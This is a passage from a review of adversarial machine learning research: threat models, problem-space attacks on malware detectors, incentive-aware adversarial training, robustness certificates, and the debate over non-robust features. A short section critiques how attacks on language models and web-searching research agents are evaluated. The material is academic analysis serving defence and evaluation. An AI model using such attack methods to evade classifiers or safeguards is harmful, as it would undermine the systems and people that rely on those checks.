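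Gilmer and colleagues could not find a convincing real case that required indistinguishable changes. Subtle changes often help an attacker, for instance by delaying discovery, but if they fail she can try more visible ones. When they published their review in 2018, well over fifty papers on defences used the norm ball, which is closest to the class of indistinguishable changes.

### Constraints on software and other real objects

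An attacker can usually set the pixels of a digital picture to any values, but she has less freedom with a program. A malware detector may convert an app into a list of numbers, for example by recording which permissions the app requests. The attacker may know which list would look harmless to the detector and still not know how to write a working app that produces it.

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, distinguish the problem space, which contains the objects themselves, from the feature space, which contains the lists of numbers that represent them. A feature mapping $\varphi$ turns an object $z$ into its features $x = \varphi(z)$. They identify four kinds of constraint on an attacker who must produce a real object.

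The available transformations are the changes the attacker can make, such as adding parts to a program but not removing them. Preserved semantics means that the altered object must still do what she needs. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, so Pierazzi and colleagues define this constraint by a set of tests that the original and the altered program must both pass with the same results. Plausibility means that the object must look normal to a person who inspects it, which often only people can check. The object must also survive preprocessing, meaning routine steps such as compressing an image or removing unused code. An attack that depends on artefacts these steps remove will fail even if it would have worked against the classifier alone.

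Write $\Gamma$ for all four constraints together and $T(z)$ for the object after a series of changes $T$. The perturbation set in feature space is then

$$\mathcal{P}(x) = \{\varphi(T(z)) : T(z) \text{ satisfies } \Gamma\}.$$

This set may have a very irregular shape, because changing one feature often forces changes in others. Pierazzi and colleagues call these forced changes side-effect features. An attacker who tries to change her features by $\delta$ may end up with $x + \delta + \eta$, where $\eta$ contains the side effects. In the hiring example, an applicant who takes a weekend course so she can name a listed university may also gain ten hours of practice. This side effect raises her score, but in software side effects can raise or lower the score, and the attacker often can't predict which.

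Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a real object can fool the classifier only if some feature-space change within the limits implied by $\Gamma$ fools it too. They prove the converse under the extra condition that the attacker can turn every feature change within those limits into a real object. Pictures roughly meet this condition, but software generally doesn't. A change to a program's feature values may therefore fool a malware detector even though no one could write a program with those values.

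### Opponents who want only certain errors

The robust objective assumes an opponent who gains from every error, which is rarely true of people. In the previous section's invented figures, half of all applicants are skilled, and a rule that invites anyone with ten contributions is right about 85% of applicants. Suppose applicants may add or hide as many contributions as they like. Under the robust objective, unskilled applicants add contributions and get invited, while skilled ones hide theirs and get rejected, so the rule is wrong about everyone. Real applicants want invitations. If they all add contributions, with the same rule and the same permitted changes, the company invites everyone and is right about half of them.

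Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld (2024), in *Adversaries with Incentives*, measured this effect on CIFAR-10. They adversarially trained a network and tested it against opponents who could make the same small changes to an image but wanted different errors. Depending on the opponent, the errors that brought a gain were any wrong label, only three of the nine wrong labels for each class, or only one.

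| Opponent | Accuracy of the adversarially trained network |
|---|---|
| Gains from any error | 45.5% |
| Gains from three wrong labels per class (average) | 58.5% |
| Gains from one wrong label per class (average) | 69.9% |
| No attack | 79.8% |

The network was the same in every row. Accuracy depended on which labels were useful to the opponent as well as how many. Among opponents with one useful label per class, accuracy ranged from 59.8% to 77.3%, so the hardest of them lowered it nearly as much as the average opponent with three. A normally trained network got 93.1% right without an attack, so adversarial training had lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by 13.3 percentage points.

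Ehrenberg and colleagues try to recover some of this cost by using what a defender knows about the opponent's aims. A utility function $u(y, \hat y)$ gives the opponent's gain when a picture of class $y$ gets the label $\hat y$. The opponent chooses the permitted change $\delta_u$ that gives her the largest gain. The defender usually doesn't know $u$ exactly, so he lists the plausible utility functions in an incentive uncertainty set $U$ and trains for the worst of them:

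$$\min_f \max_{u \in U} \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(y, f(x+\delta_u))\big]$$

This is the same as adversarial training if $U$ contains every possible utility function, and the same as ordinary training if $U$ contains only the utility function of an opponent who gains nothing from any error. Sets in between express partial knowledge, such as a belief that sellers on a marketplace want their goods to look more expensive and never cheaper.

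In one test, the defender assumed that opponents gained only from making the network confuse animals with vehicles. The table shows the accuracy of the same kind of network after three types of training.

| Training | No attack | Worst opponent who confuses animals with vehicles | Opponent who gains from any error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Against animal–vehicle confusions | 85.1% | 73.4% | 33.4% |
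| Against any error | 79.8% | 67.4% | 45.5% |

When the assumption is correct, the narrower training improves accuracy over adversarial training by 6 points under attack and by about 5 points without an attack. When it is wrong and the opponent accepts any error, accuracy falls to 33.4%, 12 points below adversarial training. The benefit also depends on which assumption the defender makes. Training on the assumption that opponents want confusions within a category, such as a dog labelled as a cat, gains only about 3 points under attack and loses about 1 point without an attack. Most successful attacks already produce confusions of this kind, so ruling out the others does little to help the defender.

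A defender who is unsure which opponent they will face can train mainly against the expected one and sometimes against others chosen at random. Ehrenberg and colleagues found that this reduced the harm of a wrong guess, but it still protected less well against the worst unexpected opponents than adversarial training did.

### Failed attacks and certificates

Researchers mostly estimate a classifier's accuracy under attack by searching for permitted changes that cause errors. Finding one shows that the classifier fails on that input, but such a change may exist even if they find none, because the search covers only a small part of the perturbation set. Gilmer and colleagues note that measured robustness is therefore only an upper bound on true robustness. Ehrenberg and colleagues searched for attacks by following gradients, so a better search could lower their 45.5% figure.

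Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal", because it requires showing that no attack within the threat model works. Testing random changes gives little assurance of this. If a system fails on one in a billion random changes, a million tests have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure. An adversary who searches deliberately may find one much sooner.

Even a deliberate attack can fail without showing that a defence works. Some defences hide or distort the gradient that an attack follows, so the attack misses harmful changes that are still possible. An attacker who knows this can use another search method. Carlini and colleagues therefore insist on adaptive attacks, which researchers design against a particular defence with full knowledge of how it works. According to Gilmer and colleagues, three papers had shown by 2018 that 18 published defences in total were weaker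 than their designers had reported.

One sign of a poor search for attacks is that a classifier appears to do better against a stronger opponent. Ehrenberg and colleagues' results on road signs seem to include an example. A normally trained network got 5.8% of signs right when the opponent gained only from confusing signs of the same type, but 15.4% when the opponent gained from any error. The second opponent could have made all the same changes as the first, so the network could not have scored more than 5.8% against the best such opponent, and the 15.4% probably reflects a poor search.

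A certificate is a proof that no permitted change to a given input will alter the classifier's answer. The hiring formula provides a simple example because its score is a sum. If applicants can overstate their hours by at most 100 and add at most five contributions, they can gain at most $1 + 0.5 = 1.5$ points. An applicant with a score of 3 can reach at most 4.5, so they will stay below the cut-off of 5. This proof covers every combination of the permitted changes, including those nobody has tried.

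The applicant's certificate guarantees only that the answer she gets stays the same within a stated set of changes. It no longer holds if she can also take the weekend course, which adds two more points. It also doesn't show that rejecting her is right, since she may be an excellent programmer.

Neural networks are much harder to certify. Gilmer and colleagues note that computing robustness exactly within a norm ball is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. Practical methods instead prove a conservative limit on how far the score can move, so they may fail to certify inputs that are safe. Attacks and certificates together bound a network's accuracy under the best possible attack. If attacks make a network wrong on 40 of 100 pictures, and certificates prove that it stays right on 35, that accuracy is between 35% and 60%.

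Fenaux and Kerschbaum consider provable defences impractical for now because they require several orders of magnitude more computation per prediction. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, are more concerned that practitioners lack clear criteria for judging certification methods, and that the word "guaranteed" may lead users to expect more security than a certificate provides. A bank could hold a valid certificate against changes up to a given size and still lose money to a fraudster who makes larger ones.

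### How well academic threat models match real attackers

Many researchers doubt that real attackers behave like those in academic threat models. Gilmer and colleagues discuss the popular example of an attacker subtly altering a stop sign to confuse a self-driving car. The attacker could more easily put a bag over the sign or knock it down. Signs also fall over in the wind, so a safe car has to cope with missing signs anyway. Raff and colleagues point out that secretly altering a medical scan to change a diagnosis takes much more work than altering the patient's record.

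*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) made this criticism prominent. It reviewed all 88 papers on machine learning attacks or defences from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, and found that 89% tested only neural networks and 80% used benchmark data. Deployed classifiers are usually one part of a larger system, which may include fixed rules and human review. Outsiders often can't see the classifier's decisions, or learn of them only after a long delay. The paper also argues that attackers care about cost, and that simple tricks are often good enough.

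More recent work gives the criticism some support. *FRAME* (2025) found that 52% of the attacks in the research it surveyed were white-box. The share was about 55% for images and speech and about 45% for text and cybersecurity, so researchers in the fields with the most active attackers assume full knowledge somewhat less often. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) calls gradient attacks impractical against systems that monitor networks for intruders, because outsiders cannot inspect these systems or query them freely. It also reports no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients, but that claim comes from earlier work led by Apruzzese and is not an independent finding.

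Raff and colleagues go further and argue that most companies don't need robust models. They assume that all errors are equally harmful, that every attack on an ordinary model succeeds, and that a robust model is as accurate on attacked inputs as on others. Under these assumptions, if an ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of its inputs are attacks, a robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth using, even ignoring the cost of training it.

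The same comparison is more demanding with Ehrenberg and colleagues' figures. If opponents gain from any error, the adversarially trained network makes fewer errors overall than the ordinary one only when more than about 23% of inputs are attacks. If an error caused by an attacker does ten times as much harm as an ordinary one, the threshold falls to about 3%. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on how harmful a successful attack is, which varies between applications. Raff and colleagues' ratings of which attacks are realistic also rest partly on their judgment. They do recommend robust training in some cases, such as when a company sells software that attackers can obtain and study.

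Carlini and colleagues accept that norm balls are a poor match for real threats but defend them as a minimum standard. They think a classifier that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against a realistic attacker, who can usually do more. This argument holds if the realistic perturbation set contains the norm ball, or at least the part of it where the classifier fails. That is plausible for digital images, but the results of Pierazzi and colleagues show why it may not be true for software, where many small changes to the features correspond to no working program.

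Other replies concern the gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that an attacker without gradients could try random changes and keep the best ones. It assumes the rest of the attack would be much the same, but finds that gradients are good at identifying the important changes, so random search would probably take longer. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), a benchmark that tests whether AI systems can break published defences, concedes that attacks of this kind are not representative of common security exploits, but notes that methods without gradients are often enough to break a defence. A classifier is therefore not safe just because attackers don't compute gradients.

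The public record is also incomplete. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) argues that researchers readily publish attacks, while companies have little reason to describe their defences. Published work may therefore make deployed systems look weaker than they are. Companies may be equally reluctant to report successful attacks, and if so, the lack of reports is weak evidence that few occur.

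Threat models are harder to write for language models. *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2025) argues that earlier research had clear tasks, such as keeping an image classifier accurate under small changes, but that researchers now study aims that are hard to define formally, such as making a model produce "harmful" responses. This makes it difficult to tell whether an attack has succeeded or to compare defences.

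Evaluations of newer systems also fall short of the standards that Carlini and colleagues set in 2019. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026) reviews work on AI systems that search the web in many steps and write reports. Of the studies it reviewed, 55.9% used simulated or offline document collections and only 32.4% used the real web. Fourteen studies tested defences, but almost none of them designed attacks against a known defence.

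*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) recommends dividing the problem into smaller parts with precise goals, which would make claims easier to falsify. It acknowledges the objection that this could widen the gap between research and real threats. Deployed chatbots, for example, often filter inputs and outputs, and their operators may watch for suspicious accounts. A test of the model alone can have a clear threat model and still leave out the defences that an attacker would meet first.

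## Predictive features that a threat model treats as illegitimate

Adversarial training usually lowers a network's accuracy on unaltered pictures. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) offer the explanation that some of the patterns an adversary can exploit are also good evidence about the right answer, so a network that has to withstand the adversary must give up that evidence.

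### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues consider two classes, written $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. They treat a feature as any function $f$ that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. A feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y \cdot f(x)\big] \ge \rho \quad \text{for some } \rho > 0.$$

A feature is robustly useful if this is still true after the adversary has made the worst change she can. With $\mathcal{P}(x)$ for the perturbation set, the condition is

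$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{x' \in \mathcal{P}(x)} y \cdot f(x')\Big] \ge \gamma \quad \text{for some } \gamma > 0,$$

where "inf" stands for the lowest value within her reach. A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition with $\rho$ clearly above zero and fails the second even for $\gamma = 0$. As in the robust objective, the label $y$ stays the same whatever the adversary does.

The second condition depends on $\mathcal{P}(x)$, so whether a feature counts as robust depends on the threat model. If the adversary can't change the input, the two conditions coincide and every useful feature is robust. If she can submit any input, no feature is robust, because a feature with mean 0 takes both positive and negative values, and she can always choose an input that gives a value with the wrong sign.

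Sorting features by robustness is separate from the causal test. Hours of practice pass the causal test, but the number reported on the form is non-robust if applicants can write whatever they like. The university feature fails the causal test but is robust if only full degrees count.

Ordinary training applies only the first condition. A learning algorithm designed to reduce errors on its training data will use any feature that helps. Ilyas and colleagues remark that ears or a tail are no more natural to a classifier than an equally predictive pattern that people can't see.

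### An example with one strong feature and many weak ones

This example adapts one from *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras et al., 2019), with numbers chosen for convenience. Each input has 101 numbers. The first is $+1$ or $-1$, and its sign matches the label 90% of the time. The other 100 are independent and normally distributed with variance 1, and each has a mean of $+0.2$ when the label is $+1$ and $-0.2$ when the label is $-1$.

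A single weak feature has the right sign only 58% of the time. The average of all 100 has the same mean, 0.2, but a standard deviation of only 0.1. It has the wrong sign only when it falls more than two standard deviations below its mean, so it is right 97.7% of the time. A classifier trained in the ordinary way would benefit from relying mainly on this average.

Now suppose an adversary can shift every number by up to $\epsilon$. She pushes all the weak features against the label, which lowers the mean of their average to $0.2 - \epsilon$. The strong feature keeps its sign unless she can shift it by at least 1.

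| Largest shift $\epsilon$ | Strong feature is right | Average of weak features is right | Robust usefulness of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 97.7% | 0.89 |
| 0.05 | 90% | 93.3% | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 84.1% | 0.45 |
| 0.4 | 90% | 2.3% | −0.89 |

The last column gives the left-hand side of the second condition. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, derives a simple formula for it that covers any feature that is a weighted sum of the inputs:

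$$\mathbb{E}\big[y \cdot f(x)\big] - \epsilon\,\frac{\lVert a \rVert_*}{\lVert a \rVert_\Sigma}$$

Here $a$ is the list of weights, $\lVert a \rVert_*$ is the most that a change of size 1 can move the weighted sum, and $\lVert a \rVert_\Sigma$ measures how much the sum varies over ordinary data. For the average of the weak features, the two norms are 1 and about 0.224, so the formula gives $0.89 - 4.47\epsilon$.

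Every row of the table uses the same data with a different permitted shift, and the shift determines which feature a designer should prefer. The average becomes less accurate than the strong feature at a shift of about 0.07, but it counts as robust until the shift reaches 0.2. A designer may therefore have good reason to drop a feature that is robust by the formal definition.

Goh also looked for useful, non-robust features in real pictures of trucks and frogs from CIFAR-10. He split the pictures into component patterns and found none that was both useful and non-robust by itself. He could build such a feature by adding many non-robust components together, much like the sum of weak features in the example.

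### The relabelling experiment

The example shows that useful, non-robust features could exist. To test whether image classifiers learn them from real pictures, Ilyas and colleagues used a four-step process to build a training set in which, as far as possible, only such features predicted the right answer.

1. They trained an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10.
2. For each training picture, they picked a target class. In one version they picked it at random. In the other they used a fixed rule that moved every class to the next one on the list, so that every cat got the target "deer".
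3. They searched for a tiny change that made the classifier give the target class. The change could be no larger than 0.5 in the $p=2$ norm, with pixel values between 0 and 1.
4. They labelled the altered picture with the target class and put it in the new training set.

To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled, with ordinary-looking cats labelled "deer". Ilyas and colleagues trained a classifier on this set alone and tested it on unaltered pictures with their true labels. It got 63.3% right with random targets and 43.7% with fixed targets, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. On a set of larger pictures in nine broad classes, the figures were 87.9% and 64.4%, compared with 96.6% after normal training.

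The tiny changes were the only systematic link between the cats labelled "deer" and real deer. So a classifier that learned to recognise real deer by training on these pictures must have used some feature of the changes that also occurs in real pictures of deer.

The 63.3% overstates what non-robust features can do by themselves. Suppose that a robust feature is $+1$ for cats and $-1$ for dogs. Random relabelling removes its link with the label, but the attack may then push it by 0.1 towards the target class, which creates a faint new link. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured this effect with ten features that provably withstood small changes. A simple classifier that used only these features, trained on the random-target pictures, got 23.5% of the ordinary CIFAR-10 test right. This is a minimum, since more complex robust features might do better. (Goh sets the 23.5% against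 a total of 88%, which seems to be the figure for the larger pictures.)

With fixed targets, the same test gave 6.8% accuracy, which is worse than guessing, so Goh found no leakage there. The fixed rule makes visible features misleading. A classifier that learned what a cat looks like from this set would call every real cat a deer and score close to zero.

Ilyas and colleagues also checked how often the fixed-target classifier followed the rule instead of the true label. It gave the next class on the list for 16.2% of the test pictures and the true class for 43.7%. When they built the training set with an adversarially trained classifier, whose answers rarely change when a picture is slightly altered, the new classifier instead gave the next class for 65.5% of pictures and the true class for 5.8%.

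Other researchers repeated the fixed-target experiment and got lower scores. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, reported 33.4%, and Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, reported 21.9%. The effect seems to be real, but its size depends on details of the attack and the training.

Ilyas and colleagues also ran the opposite experiment, trying to remove non-robust features from the data. For each training picture, they started from an unrelated picture and adjusted it until an adversarially trained network's internal values were close to those for the original. A classifier trained normally on the resulting pictures got 85.4% of unaltered test pictures right, and 48.2% under attacks of size up to 0.25. A classifier trained normally on the original pictures got only 4.5% right under the same attacks.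 Changing the data alone made the classifier harder to attack, although direct adversarial training did much better, at 82.5%.

### Two ways of measuring distance

Ilyas and colleagues also study a case simple enough to solve exactly. The two classes are normal distributions centred at $\mu$ and $-\mu$, with the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how widely the data spread in each direction. The best classifier measures distance relative to this spread, so a step of a given length counts for more in directions where the data vary less. But the adversary measures her changes by ordinary straight-line distance, which treats all directions alike.

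They let the adversary make changes of any size but charge her for it, at a rate set by a constant $C$. The attack then raises the classifier's loss by

$$\operatorname{tr}\Big[\big(I + (C\Sigma - I)^{-1}\big)^2\Big] - d \;=\; \sum_{i=1}^{d}\left(\frac{C\sigma_i}{C\sigma_i - 1}\right)^2 - d,$$

where $d$ is the number of directions and $\sigma_i$ is the variance in direction $i$. For a fixed total variance, this is smallest when all the variances are equal.

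With two directions, a total variance of 2, and $C = 10$, the attack adds 0.47 to the loss if both variances are 1, and 3.12 if they are 1.8 and 0.2. In the second case, a step of length 1 covers 2.2 standard deviations of the data in the narrow direction but only 0.75 in the wide one. The same step therefore has much more effect in the narrow direction, which makes that direction the non-robust feature.

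Ilyas and colleagues conclude that vulnerability is a misalignment between the two measures of distance. This is slightly too strong, since the attack still adds 0.47 to the loss when the measures agree perfectly, and the mismatch accounts only for the rest. The loss here also measures how poorly the altered data fit the learned distributions. The formula leaves out the distance between the class centres, so it can't be used to work out how many inputs the classifier would get wrong.

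Ilyas and colleagues also show that robust training in this setting learns the same centres as ordinary training, but its estimate of the spread blends the data's true spread with an equal spread in every direction. The larger the input changes it must withstand, the closer the estimate gets to equal spread. The classifier so trained treats the direction in which the data varies little as noisier than it is and relies on it less, even though that direction is informative. Ilyas and colleagues therefore see adversarial training as a way of imposing people's assumptions about which inputs are similar, and they describe the features as non-robust "under a human-selected notion of similarity".

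### Adversarial examples without useful features

In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) showed that an attack can succeed without changing any useful feature. He trained eleven networks of the same design from different random starting points, then searched for changes to an input that made one network predict the target class while the other ten still predicted the right one. If a change added real evidence for the target class, it should have affected the other ten as well.

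These attacks fooled the first network about 99% of the time. They fooled a newly trained network only 0.8% or 1.7% of the time, depending on the norm, while standard attacks fooled it 52.1% or 82.5% of the time. Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-target experiment with his own altered pictures. The new classifier labeled under 3% of the ordinary test pictures correctly and followed the misleading rule for over 70% of them. Nakkiran calls such examples bugs in one particular network because the changes contained nothing that helped classify real pictures.

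In another test, Nakkiran generated all-black and all-white pictures with a little noise in the pixels, and gave 10% of them the wrong label. The data had no obvious weak point, since a simple rule for telling black from white can withstand changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel. Nakkiran then trained a network until it fitted 99.9% of 10,000 examples, including the wrong labels. A change of 0.01 was enough to change the network's answer on almost every test picture. When he stopped the training early, the network was robust, so the vulnerability came from fitting the wrong labels too closely.

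Ilyas's team accept these results. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), they claim that fixing bugs will not be enough to eliminate adversarial examples, because useful non-robust features would remain. They say they never meant to claim that adversarial examples can't be bugs, or that the data alone cause them. They add that Nakkiran's examples support their explanation of why attacks transfer between networks, which is that networks trained on similar data learn similar non-robust features. An attack that uses no such features should therefore not transfer, and Nakkiran's did not.

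Nakkiran's repetition of the original experiment only partly supports them. With standard attacks in the $p=2$ norm, the new classifier gave the true class more often than the class the rule predicted (33.2% against 27.3%). With $p=\infty$, it gave the true class less often (23.7% against 40.4%). A network may rely more on visible features even when useful non-robust ones are available.

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, suggested that the new classifier might be copying the old one, a process called distillation. The altered pictures and their labels record how the old classifier behaves, so another network could learn the same behavior from enough of them. Ilyas's team reply that the experiment also works when the two networks have different designs, so the new one can't be copying the old one's weights. It could be copying the features the old network uses, but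 they consider this to be their own hypothesis. If those features had no value for real pictures, the copy would fail on them too. Nakkiran's result also counts against the idea that any set of pictures on which the old network is consistent would be enough.

### Objections to the definition

Nakkiran also considers the definition of a non-robust feature vacuous, because every dataset has such features. One can be built from any robust feature, such as the number of hours in a supervised log that records only whole hours. The new feature equals the number of hours when that number is whole, and its negative otherwise. The two features agree on every record the company will ever see, so they are equally useful. But the new one is non-robust if the threat model permits an adversary to submit 200.001 hours. It meets the definition even though no sensible learning algorithm would produce it.

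The existence of non-robust features is not enough to show that the data is special. We also need to ask which features the classifiers in question are likely to learn. Ilyas and colleagues address this question in their experiments, but not in their definition of non-robust features.

Goh points out another weakness in the definition. A mixture of a useful, robust feature and a useless one that is easy to change can count as useful and non-robust, even though all its predictive value comes from the robust part and all its vulnerability from the useless part. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definition permits such mixtures but argue that their fixed-target experiment rules them out as the explanation. If mixtures were the explanation, the attack would change only the useless part, and the robust part would still point to the original class. A classifier trained on the altered pictures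 would then learn to link the robust part with the wrong label and would fail on the ordinary test.

### Parts of visible features

If networks do learn useful non-robust features, these might still be parts of things people can see. Springer and colleagues distinguish small parts of a visible pattern, such as the texture of a dog's nose, from dataset artefacts unrelated to what people see. A small change can alter the nose's texture without altering the dog's shape, so a feature that responds to the texture may be non-robust even though it detects part of a real dog.

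To test whether robust and non-robust features are related, researchers trained classifiers on relabelled pictures, where mainly non-robust features are useful. They then tested the classifiers on pictures rebuilt from the internal values of robust networks, where only robust features should be useful. If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, the classifier trained with random target labels should have done no better than guessing. On rebuilt CIFAR-10 pictures, it got between 21% and 23% right, compared with 10% for guessing.

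Some of this could be leakage, so they repeated the test with fixed targets. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to between 11% and 14%, just above guessing. On the nine-class pictures it was between 22% and 24%, about double the 11% expected from guessing. At least some non-robust features therefore seem to belong to patterns that people recognise. The result depends on how well the rebuilt pictures exclude non-robust features, and later work gives some reason to doubt that they do.

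When Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment, a network trained on the rebuilt images withstood small attacks reasonably well. But when attacks could change each pixel value by up to 8/255, it classified only 2.0% of images correctly, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained network. Most of the successful attacks at that size used non-robust features, which suggests that the network had still learned them from images meant to contain none.

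### Usefulness beyond labelled pictures

Li, Wang and colleagues argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) that predicting labels is too weak a test of whether a feature is real. If someone added the same meaningless patch to every picture of a cat, a classifier would learn that the patch means "cat". Li and colleagues think a truly useful feature should also help a network that learns in ways other than predicting labels.

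Li and colleagues therefore tried three methods that learn from pictures without labels. In contrastive learning, a network learns to match different versions of the same picture; in masked image modelling, it learns to fill in hidden parts; and in diffusion modelling, it learns to remove added noise. They used these methods and ordinary supervised learning to train networks on pictures built to contain mainly robust or mainly non-robust features. They then trained a simple classifier on what each network had learned and compared its accuracy with the same method's accuracy on normal pictures.

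On CIFAR-10, images with robust features kept at least 79% of the normal accuracy under every method. Images with non-robust features worked well with supervised learning but kept only 31% under the worst method. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning.

This is good evidence that non-robust features are less versatile, but it does not contradict the original claim, which was only that they help to predict labels. Li and colleagues extracted the features from supervised networks, so it is unsurprising that supervised learning made the best use of them. Training a network to fill in missing patches may do little to preserve a faint pattern that matters only for telling cats from deer. That makes the pattern unreal only under Li and colleagues' stricter standard.

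### How common each kind of adversarial example is

Adversarial examples can exploit either useful features or bugs, and Crawford and colleagues developed a way to tell which an attack has used. They train four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting points and measure how much the four networks' average prediction changes between the original picture and the altered one. They then divide this change by the typical difference in prediction between normal pictures of the two classes. A score near 1 means that the other networks also classify the altered picture much as they would a normal picture of the new class, so the attack has probably changed features that all the networks use. A score near 0 points to a bug in the attacked network.

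The table shows the share of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 with a score below 0.1.

| Largest change per pixel value | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | 3.5% |

Against an ordinary network, most successful attacks of the smallest size exploit bugs, while almost all those at the usual limit of 8/255 use features that other networks share. Whether adversarial examples are bugs or features therefore also depends on the threat model.

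The two kinds also behave differently. When Crawford and colleagues randomly flipped, cropped, rotated or recoloured pictures altered by Nakkiran's method, the network returned to the right answer for 86% of them, compared with 4.5% for standard attacks. A training method that makes a network less sensitive to small changes in its own weights cut the share of low scores at 1/255 from 64.3% to 27.8%. It did not increase the size of the change an attacker needed to alter the shared features, whereas adversarial training roughly quadrupled it.

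All five networks have the same design and learn from the same pictures, so the score can't distinguish a mistake they all make from a feature of the data. Crawford and colleagues also expect many attacks to use both weaknesses at once, which makes any cut-off somewhat arbitrary.

### Real patterns of disputed use

The philosopher Cameron Buckner (2020), in *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning*, suggests that these patterns may be real without being properties of the objects in the pictures. They might be artefacts of the way a network processes its input. Lens flare, for example, comes from light passing through a camera's lens and isn't part of the scene. Viewers may mistake it for an object, but those who understand it can use it to work out where the sun was.

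Buckner distinguishes between whether a pattern is predictive and whether people should rely on it. Networks may use information that we can't interpret, and that information could be valuable in science if researchers learned when to trust it. Until then, a good score on test images is weak grounds for relying on it in new conditions.

Whether a classifier in use should rely on non-robust features depends largely on who can alter its inputs. In Ilyas and colleagues' tests, the ordinary network classified 95.3% of unaltered pictures correctly and the adversarially trained network 90.8%. With changes of up to 0.5 in the $p=2$ norm, the ordinary network got none right and the adversarially trained network got 70.9%. A museum sorting its own photographs would lose accuracy by giving up non-robust features, while a website that checks pictures from strangers might have good reason to give them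 up.

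## Permitted changes that alter the true answer

The robust objective assumes that no permitted change alters the right answer. This is usually true of invisible changes to a photograph. The assumption fails for an applicant who is free to practise, because practice can improve the applicant's actual ability, and it can fail for pictures too.

### Three definitions of a successful attack

If a permitted change can alter the right answer, it is no longer obvious which answers are mistakes. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found three definitions of a successful attack in the literature. For an input $x$, the classifier's answer is $f(x)$ and the true label is $O(x)$. The adversary changes $x$ into $x'$. The function $O$ is an oracle, which is whatever we take to give the true label of any input. For pictures, it is usually a panel of people.

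| Definition | The attack succeeds if | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | $f(x') \ne f(x)$ | The classifier's answer has changed |
| Corrupted instance | $f(x') \ne O(x)$ | The answer differs from the true label of the original input |
| Error region | $f(x') \ne O(x')$ | The answer differs from the true label of the changed input |

Suppose inputs are single numbers, the true label is "positive" for 0 and above and "negative" below 0, and the classifier is always right. An adversary who may shift an input by up to 0.3 moves 0.1 to −0.1, which changes the classifier's answer from "positive" to "negative". This is a successful attack under the prediction-change definition. It is also one under the corrupted-instance definition, because the new answer differs from the original input's true label. It is not a successful attack under the error-region definition, because "negative"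 is the correct label for −0.1.

If inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, she can succeed on the following shares of them.

| Classifier | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Positive" from 0 upwards (always right) | 30% | 30% | 0% |
| "Positive" from 0.2 upwards | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Always "negative" | 0% | 50% | 65% |

The useless classifier in the last row looks safest under the prediction-change definition. Only the error-region definition distinguishes the perfect classifier from the one with the misplaced threshold.

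All three definitions agree if the classifier is right about the original inputs and no permitted change alters the true label. Diochnos and colleagues call the second condition "truth proximity" and recommend the error-region definition when it may not hold.

They also show how much the definitions can differ for rules that require every item on a list. Suppose a job needs two particular skills, but the company's program has learned to require those two and 18 others, and each applicant has each skill with probability one half. Changing the program's answer takes ten altered skills on average, so the program looks very robust. But making its answer wrong takes only about one altered skill on average, and never more than three, because once an applicant has the two necessary skills she is qualified, and the program will almost certainly still reject her.

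A perfect classifier has no error region to exploit, but an almost perfect one may still be vulnerable. Diochnos and colleagues calculate that if inputs are random strings of 10,000 bits and a classifier misclassifies 1% of them, an adversary who can flip about 117 bits can reach an error from half of all inputs. This holds for any classifier and any true rule, but it may not apply to photographs or job applications, which are not random bits.

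The error-region definition is hard to apply in practice because it needs a true label for $x'$, and nobody has labelled the changed inputs. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (Wang, Webb and Rainforth, 2019) therefore uses the corrupted-instance definition, which needs only the labels already in the dataset. The robust objective uses the same definition.

Sometimes the original label is the right comparison. If an applicant who has practised for 200 hours falsely writes "400" on the form, the company still wants to know whether someone with 200 hours of practice is good enough for the job. But if she practises for another 200 hours and becomes good enough, the corrupted-instance definition counts her deserved invitation as a successful attack, because it still uses her original label.

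### Sensitivity and invariance

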